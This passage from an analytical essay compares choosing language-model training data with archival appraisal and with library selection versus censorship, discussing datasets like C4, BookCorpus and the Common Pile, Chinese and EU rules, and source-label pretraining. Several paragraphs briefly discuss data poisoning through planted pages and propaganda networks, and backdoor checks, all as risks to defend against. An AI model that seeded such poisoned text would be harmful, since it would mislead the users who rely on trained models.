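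Desai and colleagues describe how archivists consult the people affected by hateful language in colonial archives, then mark or annotate it without removing it. The notes work because readers see them next to the documents. Developers can't simply copy this method. A warning in a separate database would help the engineers, but the model would learn from it only if it were in the training text.

Excluding a web page from training data usually does less damage than rejecting a record from an archive. A record that an archivist turns down may be shredded, and no later archivist can reverse that decision. Filtering out a web page doesn't remove it from the web, so developers can still use it to train the next model.

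There are two qualifications. First, web pages disappear, and Desai and colleagues note that a corpus may end up with the only surviving copy of one. Second, if people increasingly ask a model instead of searching for themselves, a page the model never learned from will reach fewer of them, even if it stays online.

Developers can also check their choices sooner than archivists, who may never find out whether they chose well because the historians who could tell them haven't been born. A developer can train small models on several selections of text and compare them within weeks, as *DataComp-LM* did. But these experiments show only how the models perform on the chosen tests. A developer who tests only science and programming will learn which text helps with those subjects, and may never notice that the model has become worse at understanding a dialect.

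Scale matters less than it might seem. If a cubic foot of paper holds 2,500 pages of 500 tokens each, the auditing records that Schellenberg's colleagues appraised came to about 80 billion tokens. Reflection's Beam model trained on about 170 times as much distinct text, which is more than any committee could read. But the committee in Washington judged whole series of records without reading every page. Developers could do something similar by having people examine the largest sources and samples of the rest, and leaving single pages to software.

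### Which lessons carry over

Developers can't follow Jenkinson's central rule and leave selection to the people who create the text, because spammers and attackers create text too, and most of a raw crawl consists of duplicates and pages of little use. But his warning that selection always loses something does apply, and it gives developers a reason to keep track of the losses.

Model developers can keep what they reject more cheaply than archivists can. At four or five bytes per token, the English and technical web text that Reflection's filters rejected for Beam would take up about 200 terabytes, a small expense for a company that trains such models. Keeping it, with the reason for each rejection, would let engineers reverse a decision if a filter turned out to be unfair or a source's status changed. Developers should not keep pages whose owners have refused permission, but they could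 record how many they excluded and from what kinds of site.

A mission statement is also useful because developers can check the corpus against it. "High-quality English text" is too vague for that. If the statement were "English as people speak and write it in every region of the United States", developers could see that a corpus of news, encyclopedias and research papers doesn't meet it. They would still have to collect the missing text. Ham's colleagues in Wisconsin had to contact protest groups before the groups dissolved, and a developer who wants everyday speech will have to pay people to record it.

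Schellenberg's preference for differing judgements is harder to apply to chatbots. A historian who finds nothing in one archive can travel to another, but someone who relies on a single chatbot depends on its developer's selection. Having many chatbots with different gaps would help society as a whole more than it would help that person. Differences between developers' selections would still make it easier to discover what each had left out, if developers published enough about their choices for outsiders to compare them.

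## When does a librarian's selection become censorship?

Librarians mostly choose among published works, so a book that one library rejects is usually still available in other libraries and in shops. Readers know that such books exist, and some complain when a library refuses to buy one or buys one they dislike. Librarians have therefore spent decades trying to explain how choosing books differs from censoring them.

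### How a library chooses

Collection development is how a library plans what to acquire, keep and discard. It normally starts from a written policy that sets out whom the library serves and how staff should judge a book. The American Library Association's guidance *Evaluating Library Collections* (1973, last amended 2019) lists accuracy, relevance, cost, use and community interest among the possible criteria.

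Librarians can't read most new books, so they rely on reviews and lists of recommended titles. They also hand part of the work to suppliers. Under a standing order, a supplier sends every new title of a certain kind, such as each volume in a series. Under an approval plan, it sends books that match a profile the library writes, and staff return the ones they don't want. Staff also weed the shelves, discarding books that are worn, out of date or unread.

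Osburn (1990), in *Impact of Collection Management Practices on Intellectual Freedom*, argues that bias can enter at each of these steps without anyone intending it. Policies commonly tell staff to consider a work's author, publisher, language and national origin, all of which could also be grounds for censorship. A librarian who has time to consult only a few readers tends to pick like-minded ones. If nobody is responsible for a subject and everyone on the staff dislikes it, the library may never buy anything on it.

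Money can have a similar effect. As journals took up more of academic libraries' budgets, libraries had less to spend on books. The balance of subjects changed too, because some disciplines depend on books more than others. Osburn attributes this to economic pressure, not planning. A developer's training data can shift toward state news agencies in the same way when newspapers charge for their archives and the agencies give theirs away.

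### Demand against value

Librarians have long disagreed about whether to buy what readers ask for or what experts judge good. Those who favour buying what readers ask for argue that taxpayers fund public libraries and should get the books they want. Others reply that readers can't request a book they have never heard of.

The sociologist Marjorie Fiske and her team interviewed California librarians in the late 1950s. According to Latham (2014), in *Heat, Humility, and Hubris*, more than half of the 69 public librarians saw meeting readers' requests as their main duty, only five selected books on value alone, and the rest combined the two. *The Fiske Report* (2010), a blog post on the study from In the Library with the Lead Pipe, quotes a passage that describes selection by demand as "a snap", since staff could pass on requests and see what the local bookshops were selling.

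Buying on demand reduces the influence of the librarian's own taste, but it doesn't necessarily prevent censorship. Fiske found that librarians who restricted controversial books usually favoured this approach. A librarian who wants to please the public may also want to avoid offending it. Osburn adds that usage figures may reflect only convenience or the prejudices of a small minority, while an expert's ideal collection may not suit the community.

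Developers have chosen training text by both demand and value. OpenAI used demand when it picked pages for WebText by Reddit users' votes, and developers use value when they filter text with a classifier that favours prose like Wikipedia's.

### Asheim's distinction

The best-known attempt to separate selection from censorship is *Not Censorship But Selection* (1953), by the American librarian Lester Asheim. He admitted that the distinction can sound like self-flattery: "I select but he censors." The argument for the distinction has six steps.

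1. Some exclusions are not the librarian's decision. A library that leaves out an illegal book is obeying the law, so the question concerns only lawful books.
2. The reader's immediate loss is the same either way. Someone who can't borrow *Ulysses* goes without it whether customs officers, a pressure group or the librarian kept it out.
3. The reach of the decision doesn't separate selection from censorship. In a small town, the library may be the only real source of books. If reach were decisive, a small library that passed over an expensive scholarly book would be censoring, and a city library that refused a minority political opinion would not.
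4. Every library has to reject books, because none has the room or money for all of them. But librarians would turn some books down even if money were no problem, so cost is not a full explanation.
5. Selectors and censors use the same standards. Both consider the author's sincerity, the quality of the writing, the effect on readers and the customs of the community. People's judgements on these points depend partly on whether they agree with the book.
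6. The difference must therefore lie in how people apply the standards. A selector looks for reasons to keep a book, and a censor looks for reasons to reject it.

The sixth step matters because someone who searches for faults will find one in nearly every book, often a single word or scene, and then "four letters have outweighed five hundred pages". Asheim also thought that censors judge a book by outside facts, such as its author's politics, race or private life, while selectors judge the whole book by its contents. A librarian who rejects a book for fear of complaints is censoring it, even if nobody has complained.

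This makes the librarian's motive decisive, but motives are hard to observe. Asheim concedes that people claim good motives they don't have, and proposes checking their words against their actions. But no one can tell from a book's absence alone why it is missing. Morris Ernst and William Seagle, whom Asheim quotes, had already complained that a limited budget gave librarians a plausible excuse for avoiding "objectionable" books.

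Weissbord and McGreal (1990) point out that efficient censors meet little or no public opposition, and that US law also favours quiet methods. In *Board of Education v. Pico*, a Supreme Court case about school libraries, Justice Brennan wrote that removing books raised constitutional problems that adding them did not. A librarian who never buys a book is therefore safer from a lawsuit than one who buys it and later removes it.

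Outsiders can learn more from a library's pattern of purchases than from one missing book. If the library buys well-reviewed books on one side of a dispute but not books on the other side that are just as cheap and well reviewed, its budget doesn't explain the difference. But the librarian may have relied on a biased set of reviews, without wanting to suppress a view.

Asheim returned to the subject in 1983, in *Selection and Censorship: A Reappraisal*. Pressure groups such as the Moral Majority, a conservative Christian organization, had switched from asking libraries to remove books to asking them to add books the groups approved of, in numbers that would tilt the whole collection. The 1953 test works badly here, because these groups were offering reasons to include books. Asheim responded by stressing the librarian's duty to the entire community, and still held that the best remedy was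 to add ideas. That remedy is limited for a corpus. The Pravda network also added material, 3.6 million articles in a year, and a developer could hardly balance it by adding everything else.

### Books that librarians avoided in advance

Fiske's 1959 study, *Book Selection and Censorship*, is the classic evidence that librarians censor themselves. Her team interviewed 156 librarians and 48 school administrators in 26 California communities. Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for Communists had recently ended, and state politicians had tried to set up boards to review school library books.

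Nearly half of the people interviewed said they firmly believed in the freedom to read. Yet nearly two-thirds of the librarians who helped select books described rejecting one because someone might consider it or its author controversial. Nearly one-fifth habitually avoided all such material. *In the Library with the Lead Pipe* adds that 82% of the lending libraries restricted access to some items, for example by keeping them under the front desk, and that nearly a third had permanently removed controversial items.

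Fiske found little outside pressure that could explain this. One librarian who had traveled widely avoided buying books about Communism for fear that, with that history, it would look dangerous. Librarians with professional training were less restrictive than those without it, but those with long experience were more restrictive than newcomers. In a review of the study, Asheim suggested that library schools had begun to teach professional responsibility better, or that years without support had worn the older librarians down. Another reviewer noted that librarians usually resisted strongly when outsiders did attack a book.

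The study has weaknesses. The interviewers didn't record the interviews but took notes by hand, or wrote them from memory if the person objected. Latham reports that nobody has found the original data. One reviewer, David Sabsay, complained that Fiske treated librarians as restrictive if they didn't buy *Peyton Place*, a racy bestseller of little literary merit. Latham argues that some librarians may have used professional judgement about what suited their communities. She also criticizes the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who partly blamed the results on the fact that most librarians were women.

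These objections weaken the counts of missing and restricted books more than they weaken the two-thirds figure, because there the librarians themselves gave controversy as the reason. The true share could have been higher, since people may hide such decisions from an interviewer.

Later studies point the same way. Busha's 1972 survey found that Midwestern public librarians readily agreed with statements supporting intellectual freedom, but many apparently didn't feel strong enough to act on them under real or expected pressure. In 2002, Coley reported signs of self-censorship in the collections of over 80% of the Texas public high schools studied. A collection can't show a librarian's motives, so Coley's figure is weaker evidence than a librarian's own account.

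In an Education Week (2023) survey of school library staff, 63% reported no challenge to a book in their libraries over the previous two years. But 21% said someone had questioned their professional judgement, 8% had feared losing their jobs, and almost 20% had taken steps to protect their physical safety. A librarian who reads about such threats elsewhere has a reason to avoid a book before anyone objects to it.

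### When suppliers do the choosing

A supplier serves many libraries at once, so its choices can make their collections alike. Pinnell-Stevens, in *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace*, defends approval plans by arguing that the library controls every decision. Staff can return a book they don't want, but if the supplier doesn't stock a small press, that press's books never arrive, and the staff may not know what they have missed.

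Osburn similarly argues that omissions in reviews and other selection tools can make a librarian an unwitting partner in censorship. Buschman applies the point to electronic products, on which libraries spend heavily, and argues in *Librarians' Self-Censorship and Information Technologies* that librarians who fail to examine these products' drawbacks may be censoring themselves.

A small calculation shows why shared choices matter. Suppose each of ten libraries has a 30% chance of buying a certain novel from a small press. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them buys it is:

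0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03, or about 3%

If all ten libraries follow one supplier's decision, the chance that none of them owns the novel is 70%. Each library is no less likely to own it than before, but readers in the region are far more likely to find it nowhere. The same arithmetic applies to developers who share a filter or a corpus.

Real libraries fall somewhere between these extremes, because they give suppliers different profiles and buy other books separately. Osburn warns about omissions in selection tools, but doesn't compare the collections of libraries that rely on suppliers with those of libraries that don't. The mechanism is convincing, but the size of its effect remains uncertain.

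### What the American Library Association asks for

The American Library Association wants librarians to settle their principles before a dispute begins. According to its *Interpretations of the Library Bill of Rights*, every library should have a clear written policy for collection development, with a procedure for reviewing challenged books.

The American Library Association sets out its current position on what to collect in *Diverse and Inclusive Collections*, which it amended in May 2025. It says libraries should look for work by and about underrepresented groups, consider self-published, independent, small and local producers, and offer interlibrary loans where possible. A collection doesn't have to give every viewpoint equal space, but it should be fair in its range of content and ideas.

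Under the association's guidance, as in Asheim's view, refusing a book because it might cause controversy is censorship. When a work's views have become outdated or offensive, the association prefers explaining the context to removing the book. It also forbids libraries to delete or alter parts of a work. Many corpus filters would constantly break this rule, because they cut individual lines out of pages.

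Under Camden Public Library's *Collection Development Policy*, a reader challenges a book in writing, and a committee of staff, board members and two people from the community considers the objection. The book stays in the collection until the library's board makes the final decision.

This kind of procedure protects books best against individual complaints, which have become rare. According to national figures cited in the Vermont Library Association's *Do Your Library's Book Challenge Policies Meet the Current Moment?*, pressure groups, government officials and decision makers started 92% of challenges in 2025, while individual parents started less than 3%. Library boards and administrators accounted for 40%. A right of appeal to the board offers little protection when the board itself wants a book removed.

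Vague policies also cause trouble. Osburn complains that librarians almost never define "balance" or "diversity" for practical use, so they can cite balance to leave out almost anything and diversity to add almost anything. The Oregon Library Association (2026) lists vague policy language as a soft censorship practice, along with setting needlessly high standards for books on controversial subjects.

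*Of acquisitions and interference* argues that librarianship's conception of the freedom to read is too narrow because it focuses on people who interfere with a reader's choices and so misses systemic threats. For example, if publishers rarely accept books by a certain group, a reader may find none in the library even though no one has banned them. *The Softer Side of Censorship* (Cooke and Harris, 2023) argues that libraries that go along with soft censorship perpetrate implicit bias.

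The association's own position also contains a tension. It stated in its 1983 manual, which Osburn quotes, that intellectual freedom "promotes no causes" and "favors no viewpoints". Seeking out neglected groups fits that ideal only if the collection would otherwise favour everyone else. Quality filters removed school newspapers and dialect pages, which suggests that corpora often do favour everyone else, but a curator would need evidence about each collection.

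### Two corpus rules under Asheim's test

Asheim's questions apply easily enough to rules developers have used, such as C4's list of banned words and the Common Pile's hand-approved list of websites.

| Question | Banned words | Approved sites |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule look for reasons to keep a page or to reject it? | To reject it | To keep it |
| Does it consider the whole page? | No, one word is enough | No, it considers the site |
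| Does it judge contents or outside facts? | Contents, but without their meaning | Outside facts |
| What happens to a page nobody has considered? | It stays in unless it contains a listed word | It stays out |

The word list looks like censorship on Asheim's main question, and it judges a whole work by one of its parts. Long works suffer most. Suppose a listed word turns up innocently once in every 100,000 words, at random. The chance that the rule removes a harmless work of *n* words is:

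1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

That is about 0.5% for a 500-word post and 63% for a 100,000-word novel. The rule also affects groups of writers unequally, as C4's loss of African American English showed.

Pinnell-Stevens reached a similar verdict in 2002 on software that blocks websites on library computers. The software is designed to keep material out, and its makers hide the list of blocked sites, so librarians can't review what they are excluding. Guidance reprinted by the St. Joseph County Public Library calls such filtering "exclusive, not inclusive". Pinnell-Stevens considers it selection when librarians list websites they have found and evaluated.

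On that view, an approved list passes the test, but using one means judging pages by their publisher, which Asheim associated with censors. Developers have a better reason to do this than a library would. In 1953 Asheim could say that no solid studies showed that books harm their readers, but researchers have since measured what planted pages do to models. An attacker's page can also read just like a legitimate one, so its origin may be the only clue. These risks justify caution about unknown sources, though an unapproved blog may still contain something worth learning.

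The answer to the first question also depends on how someone describes the rule. "Keep only pages from these sites" and "reject pages from all other sites" produce the same corpus. CBC Diversity's *Does the digital era flip our definition of* (2012) argues that when storage is almost unlimited, curators of digital libraries no longer add books to a shelf but block access to books they could easily have kept. A developer with a copy of Common Crawl is in much the same position. A list of approved sites can remove nearly all of a crawl, while a word list like C4's removes a small part, even though approving sites sounds more generous than blocking words.

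A better question, based on Asheim's fourth step, is whether the developer would leave the page out even if there were room for it. Developers short of computing power, like librarians short of shelves, may reasonably start with the sources they know. Developers who repeat their vetted text several times have enough computing power to train on more text, so they need another reason to leave it out, such as copyright or the risk of data poisoning.

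The most serious problem with the test is that it assumes a person weighs a book's strengths against its faults, and nobody does this for a page that an automatic rule removes. An engineer who wrote a word list only to keep out pornography may have also removed a breast cancer leaflet without having any opinion about it. We can learn more about such rules by sampling the rejected pages and counting whose writing they contain than by asking what the engineer intended.

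A developer could restore some of a librarian's weighing of each work by having a language model read every page in full and instructing it to look for reasons to keep the page. This would avoid the crudest mistakes of filtering by a word list. But one model would apply the same criteria to billions of pages and repeat the same mistakes, whereas a thousand librarians make different ones. Users of the finished model would also have no catalogue to check for gaps and no way to request missing material.

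## Who decides which sources count as trusted?

The people who choose text for language models work in many places, and they are harder to find and complain to than the people who run a library. Researchers assemble public datasets, companies combine those datasets with their own crawls, publishers sell or withhold their archives, and Wikipedia's volunteers decide which subjects get an article. Governments set rules about what developers may use or must disclose.

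### Datasets that others copied

BookCorpus began as part of a project to match films with the books they were based on. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected free English books of more than 20,000 words from Smashwords, a website for self-published authors. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, examined the files years later. Only 7,185 of the 11,038 books the researchers had reported were unique, about 2% of what Smashwords had published. Romance made up 26% of the collection, and the vampire folder held 600 books.

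These criteria were reasonable for a project about films. But OpenAI then trained its first GPT model on BookCorpus, Google used it for BERT, and the developers of RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet also used it. The Pile included a rebuilt version with almost 18,000 books from the same website. A rule about price thus determined which novels several leading models of the time learned from. When told about this, one of the writers replied, "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book".

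Google researchers made C4 to train a model called T5. They used a single Common Crawl release from April 2019 and dropped every page that contained a word on their banned list. Other developers then reused both the text and the filtering rules. Meta used C4 for 15% of the training mixture of its first Llama model in 2023, and Desai and colleagues note that Dolma's quality filters borrow from C4's.

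Desai and colleagues argue that datasets gain authority from academic publication, well-known institutions and use in earlier models. A dataset can therefore seem trustworthy because others have used it, even if none of them checked it.

The Common Pile team chose more deliberately. In *Building Public Data for LLMs*, Biderman says that for licence information the team trusted only the original authors, government collections with a legally defined status, the Library of Congress, and the digital library HathiTrust. The team also picked more than 1,000 YouTube channels by hand and dropped a whole channel if it found one problem video.

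The team's auditors got more reliable results when they stopped asking "Can we use this?" and asked what would disqualify each item, though they kept less data. They were looking for false licences rather than objectionable ideas, although Asheim would have called theirs a censor's question. They still had to decide how much error to accept. If 7 papers in a sample of 1,000 have the wrong licence, a developer might keep the other 993, but the choice is less clear if 70 do. Biderman reports that each organization decides this with its own lawyers.

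### Companies that keep their lists private

Commercial developers make similar choices but seldom publish them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions, some about the largest sources of each kind of data. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the team had changed the questions and added companies. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

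Lawsuits seem to have made companies more secretive about their sources, since naming a source may help its owner to sue. Kandpal and colleagues argue that dozens of cases have barely changed where developers get their text but have greatly reduced what they disclose. Researchers at some companies told the team that lawsuits had kept them from publishing work on data.

According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, the contractor Surge AI had reportedly listed websites that its workers should use or avoid while helping to fine-tune Anthropic's Claude. The spreadsheet became public by accident, through a Google Drive folder that anyone could open. It concerned fine-tuning, not pretraining, but it suggests that a contractor may help decide which sources count as trusted.

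### Owners who sell or refuse

Publishers can remove a large amount of text from training data by refusing access. *Search GenAI <> Gemini v3* (2024), an internal Google draft that became evidence in a US monopoly case, estimates that filtering removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens from one part of the company's data. It gives the reason as "GE", which apparently stands for Google-Extended, the setting that publishers use to keep their pages out of training for Google's Gemini models. The draft also proposes restoring filtered data for a version of the model dedicated to Search, so the effect of a refusal depends on whether the developer applies it to every product.

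Some publishers can't easily refuse to let AI companies use their work. SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* describes an inquiry into whether publishers can keep their work out of Google's AI search features without losing their place in ordinary search results, which many depend on for readers. The inquiry also covers YouTube, where uploaders must let Google train AI on their videos without being paid for that use.

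Other owners sell access. OpenAI answered "Other" to the question on the European Union's disclosure form about whether it had signed commercial licences for GPT-6 Astra's training data. It described broad partnerships that may include access to archives and the right to show partners' content to users, but named no partners.

Licensing favours large rights holders and large developers. A newspaper group with a century of articles can negotiate a contract, but developers won't draw one up for a poet with forty poems online. A large company can also pay for archives that a university team can't afford. An archive's price can therefore matter as much as its quality in deciding whether a model is trained on it.

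### Wikipedia's volunteers

Developers who trust Wikipedia also depend on its editors' rules. A subject normally qualifies for an article on the English Wikipedia if it has received significant coverage in reliable, independent sources. Editors discuss in public which sources are reliable and keep a list of their verdicts. In 2017, for example, they decided that articles should generally not cite the British newspaper the *Daily Mail*.

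Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately men. Surveys by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, have put their share at around 80% or higher. *Ms. Categorized* (2021), by the sociologist Francesca Tripodi, found that fewer than 19% of the more than 1.5 million biographies in English were about women. Editors were also more likely to propose deleting a woman's biography as not notable than a man's, even when she met the criteria.

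Wikipedia's sourcing rules would produce gaps even if every editor applied them fairly. In 2018, an editor turned down a draft article about the physicist Donna Strickland because its references didn't show enough independent coverage. Strickland won a Nobel Prize later that year. Editors have little to cite about a person whom newspapers and book publishers have ignored, and even less about a community that passes on its history by word of mouth. A developer who uses Wikipedia to define good text adopts the choices of those newspapers and publishers along with the editors' own.

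### China's 5% limit

China's government tells developers how to test a source. The current rules are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers services offered to the public. A source may be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. The developer must:

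1. check a random sample before collecting anything, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy";
2. check a sample of what was collected from each source, with the same limit;
3. filter all the remaining data, for example with keywords or classifiers;
4. keep records of where the data came from, and contracts for data it bought;
5. use several sources for each language, and combine any foreign sources "reasonably" with Chinese ones.

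"Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 kinds of risk, including pornography, age discrimination, copyright infringement, incitement to overthrow the socialist system, and harm to the national image. A site full of pirated films and one full of criticism of the government could therefore fail the same test. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), a translation of a draft companion standard, includes a note that the draft's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

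Because the limit applies to the whole source, a developer must exclude an entire forum if 6% of its posts break the rules, even though the other 94% comply. The standard also sets no minimum sample size for these checks, which affects how reliable they are. If a developer reads 100 random pages, a source with 4% forbidden content has about a 21% chance of exceeding the limit, and a source with 6% has about a 44% chance of passing.

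The limit does little to prevent poisoning, because an attacker's 250 documents would make up far less than 5% of any large site and could read like ordinary prose. The standard includes a separate instruction for developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors.

Companies subject to the standard, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, helped to write it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Officials can use the standard when they register AI services, which gives developers a reason to follow it. But its English translators doubt that the stricter parts are enforceable while Chinese companies compete so hard.

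### Europe's public summary

The European Union requires developers to describe their sources but not to test them. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what they must disclose.

| Kind of data | Required detail |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Their names |
| Commercially licensed data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
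| Other private datasets | Their names, but only if already publicly known |
| Scraped websites | The crawlers, the dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Users' data | The services it came from |
| Machine-written data | The names of any models on the market that produced it |

Developers don't have to disclose the proportions. They report the total amount of text in one of three bands, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, points out that SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, is in the same band as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A company that trained mostly on licensed text and one that bought a single small archive would also tick the same box.

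Developers were slow to publish even this much. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January and found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) had found 39 summaries and evaluated 38 of them. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Google, for example, described the main domains for Gemma 4 as sites in the "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". Most developers that used Common Crawl also left out the version, which an outsider could use to look up the pages it included. AIAL now reports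 that the EU's AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied.

Smaller projects have been more specific. The summary for Bielik, a Polish model, mentions Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland. A Kashubian speaker can therefore tell that the developers included at least some text in the language.

Even full compliance would leave much unknown. A small website would rarely appear in the top 10%, and the Commission only recommends that developers tell site owners who ask whether their site was used. Developers also don't have to disclose what their quality filters rejected. The rule may help a newspaper enforce its copyright, but it gives little help to a group whose writing was left out of the training data.

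### When every model uses the same list

Desai and colleagues observe that developers commonly build on one another's methods, and Ziems and colleagues found that most corpora overlap with Common Crawl. Many models may therefore be trained on largely the same sites. Outsiders can't tell how much the sources overlap, because the European summaries reviewed in August named none of the crawled sites.

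A large overlap between developers' lists of trusted sources could matter more than the quality of any one list. Every list leaves things out, and when developers share a list, their models all lack the same information, so comparing the models won't reveal the gap. If a source on the list contains a falsehood, several models will repeat it, and a user may mistake the matching answers for confirmation.

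Five developers could share a good list that omits 20% of subjects, or each could independently choose a worse list that omits 40%.

| Chance for a given subject | One shared list | Five separate lists |
|---|---|---|
| A particular model lacks it | 20% | 40% |
| All five models lack it | 20% | 1% |
| Some models have it and others don't | 0% | 91% |

The shared list is better for someone who uses only one model, but the separate lists are better for a society that uses all five, because at least one model covers almost every subject and most gaps are visible. Real lists would fall between the two cases, since nearly every curator would approve the same leading journals. The more the lists overlap, the greater the danger that every model misses the same subjects, as with libraries that rely on one supplier.

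Some evidence suggests that different models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models on one public leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had made the models.

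That study didn't isolate the effect of shared training text. An earlier one, *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), came closer. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tested prediction systems and found that sharing training data made them more likely to fail the same people. But the experiments didn't involve lists of trusted sources for chatbots. Models may also have become similar because developers train them on one another's output or use similar methods after pretraining. Even corpora built in different ways can be alike. Ceron and colleagues found that The Pile and RefinedWeb have a similar political lean.

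The evidence therefore supports the general argument better than the specific claim that shared source lists have made today's models alike. To test that claim, researchers could train several models on one list and several others each on a different list, then compare what each group gets wrong.

A shared list also has an advantage if it is public, because more people have a reason to inspect it and one correction can improve many models. Bandy and Vincent examined BookCorpus because so many developers had used it, but their paper came out in 2021, long after GPT and BERT had been trained on it.

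### The gatekeepers of an open crawl

Supporters of vetting can reply that crawls have gatekeepers too. No crawler can copy the whole web, so its operators have to decide where to go first. Common Crawl ranks sites partly by harmonic centrality, which measures how easily people can reach a site by following links:

score of site *x* = sum of 1 ÷ *d*(*y*, *x*) over all other sites *y*

Here *d*(*y*, *x*) is the smallest number of links between site *y* and site *x*. If 10 sites link directly to a site and 100 more are two links away, it scores 10 + 50 = 60. A site with one direct link and 10 sites two links away scores 1 + 5 = 6. The crawler takes more pages from high-scoring sites, so a well-connected newspaper has an advantage over a village history society, however good the society's pages are.

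Without a curator, the people who publish most have the most influence on the corpus, so money matters too. A writer must either pay to keep a website online or publish on a platform that may block crawlers. An organization with enough money can publish millions of pages, as the Pravda network did.

Both methods therefore exclude people, and it is more useful to compare how openly they do it.

| Way of choosing | Is the rule public? | Can an excluded writer object? | Can an outsider check the result? |
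|---|---|---|---|
| Published list, such as the Common Pile | Yes | Yes, but the makers don't have to respond | Yes, by downloading the text |
| Common Crawl, before any filtering | Largely | There is no formal appeal | Yes, by searching its index |
| A company's private list or private crawl | Only in general terms | Rarely, because the writer can't tell what happened | No |

Whether the people in charge publish what they did matters more here than whether they used a list or a crawl, because a private list and a private crawl are equally hard to challenge. Common Crawl's openness also stops helping once a company applies its own filters, since outsiders can see which pages were available but not which ones the company kept.

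Both methods handle objections poorly. A site owner can block a crawler but has no comparable way to get pages included. Wikipedia comes closer to an appeals process, because people can argue against a deletion and ask other editors to review it. Its biographies are still mostly about men, so public rules and appeals don't guarantee balanced coverage. But because the process is public, Tripodi could count the biographies of women that had been proposed for deletion, while outsiders can't count the pages that a private filter rejects.

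## Can a developer keep the protection without the narrowing?

A closed list protects a model by leaving out every page from an unapproved source, whatever the page contains. Other methods let in more of the web and are meant to limit the harm it can do. Researchers have tested how several of these methods affect a model's abilities, but have much less often tested how well they protect it against planted text.

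### Putting the source in front of the text

In ordinary pretraining, a model is given the text of a page but not its source. Labelled pretraining puts the web address or some other mark at the top of each document. The developer usually trains the model to predict only the document, not the label, so the label serves as a clue to the text that follows.

Without a label, a model that reproduced its data perfectly would blend all its sources:

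P(answer) = sum over sources of P(source) × P(answer given that source)

Suppose a fifth of the text on a medical question comes from journals, which are right 98% of the time, and the rest comes from websites that are right 60% of the time. A model that reproduced this mix would give the right answer about 68% of the time (0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 60%). A model that had learned to use source labels could answer as a journal would and be right 98% of the time, without the developer discarding the websites. Labels are meant to have this effect, though real models don't copy proportions this neatly.

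In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the website before each document for the first 90% of training. They left these labels off for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for one trained without labels. The unlabelled model needed 240 billion tokens to match it. Each result comes from a single run, but labels helped at all four model sizes and with all three corpora they tried.

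Labels also let the team steer the finished model. On a common-sense test, it scored 60.9% when the address of a trivia site came before the question and 53.6% when the address was 4chan's. Putting Wikipedia's address first made the model's output less toxic.

When Gao and colleagues replaced every site name with a random string, the average score was still 56.7%, so the benefit may not have come from learning which named sites to trust. The strings indicated only which documents belonged together. The model may have learned from them which groups were more useful for training, or they may simply have organized the text better. The team leaves the question open.

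A developer might prefer a simple quality mark, since it would need no list of millions of sites. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training but quality scores and topic labels did not. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) then found that with either full addresses or fine-grained quality scores, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed 60 billion tokens to match 100 billion tokens of ordinary training. A mark with only three levels made no difference. But all the text had already passed an educational filter, so the three levels only separated good pages from slightly better ones. A mark that separated journals from anonymous websites might do more.

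### Do models learn which sources to believe?

Two experiments with artificial data suggest that a developer can keep the protection without the narrowing. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies. An eighth of the text was useful, and the rest was junk about other invented people. Models trained with the junk stored as little as one-twentieth of the useful knowledge they would have stored without it. When the useful biographies began with a special marker, the models stored half as much as they would have without the junk, and this loss disappeared when they saw each useful biography 300 times instead of 100.

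The models had no explanation of what the marker meant, but they could learn its value because the marked facts kept recurring, while most of the junk facts appeared once or never. Repeated text can be worth memorizing without being true, so models might learn to treat a propaganda site that repeats its claims thousands of times the same way.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) came closer to testing belief. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

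1. The model saw questions and answers about famous people under random aliases, along with statements saying who each alias was. Statements with one tag agreed with the answers, and statements with another tag contradicted them.
2. The model then saw new statements with both tags, about new aliases and with no questions to check them against.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if the statement had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters.

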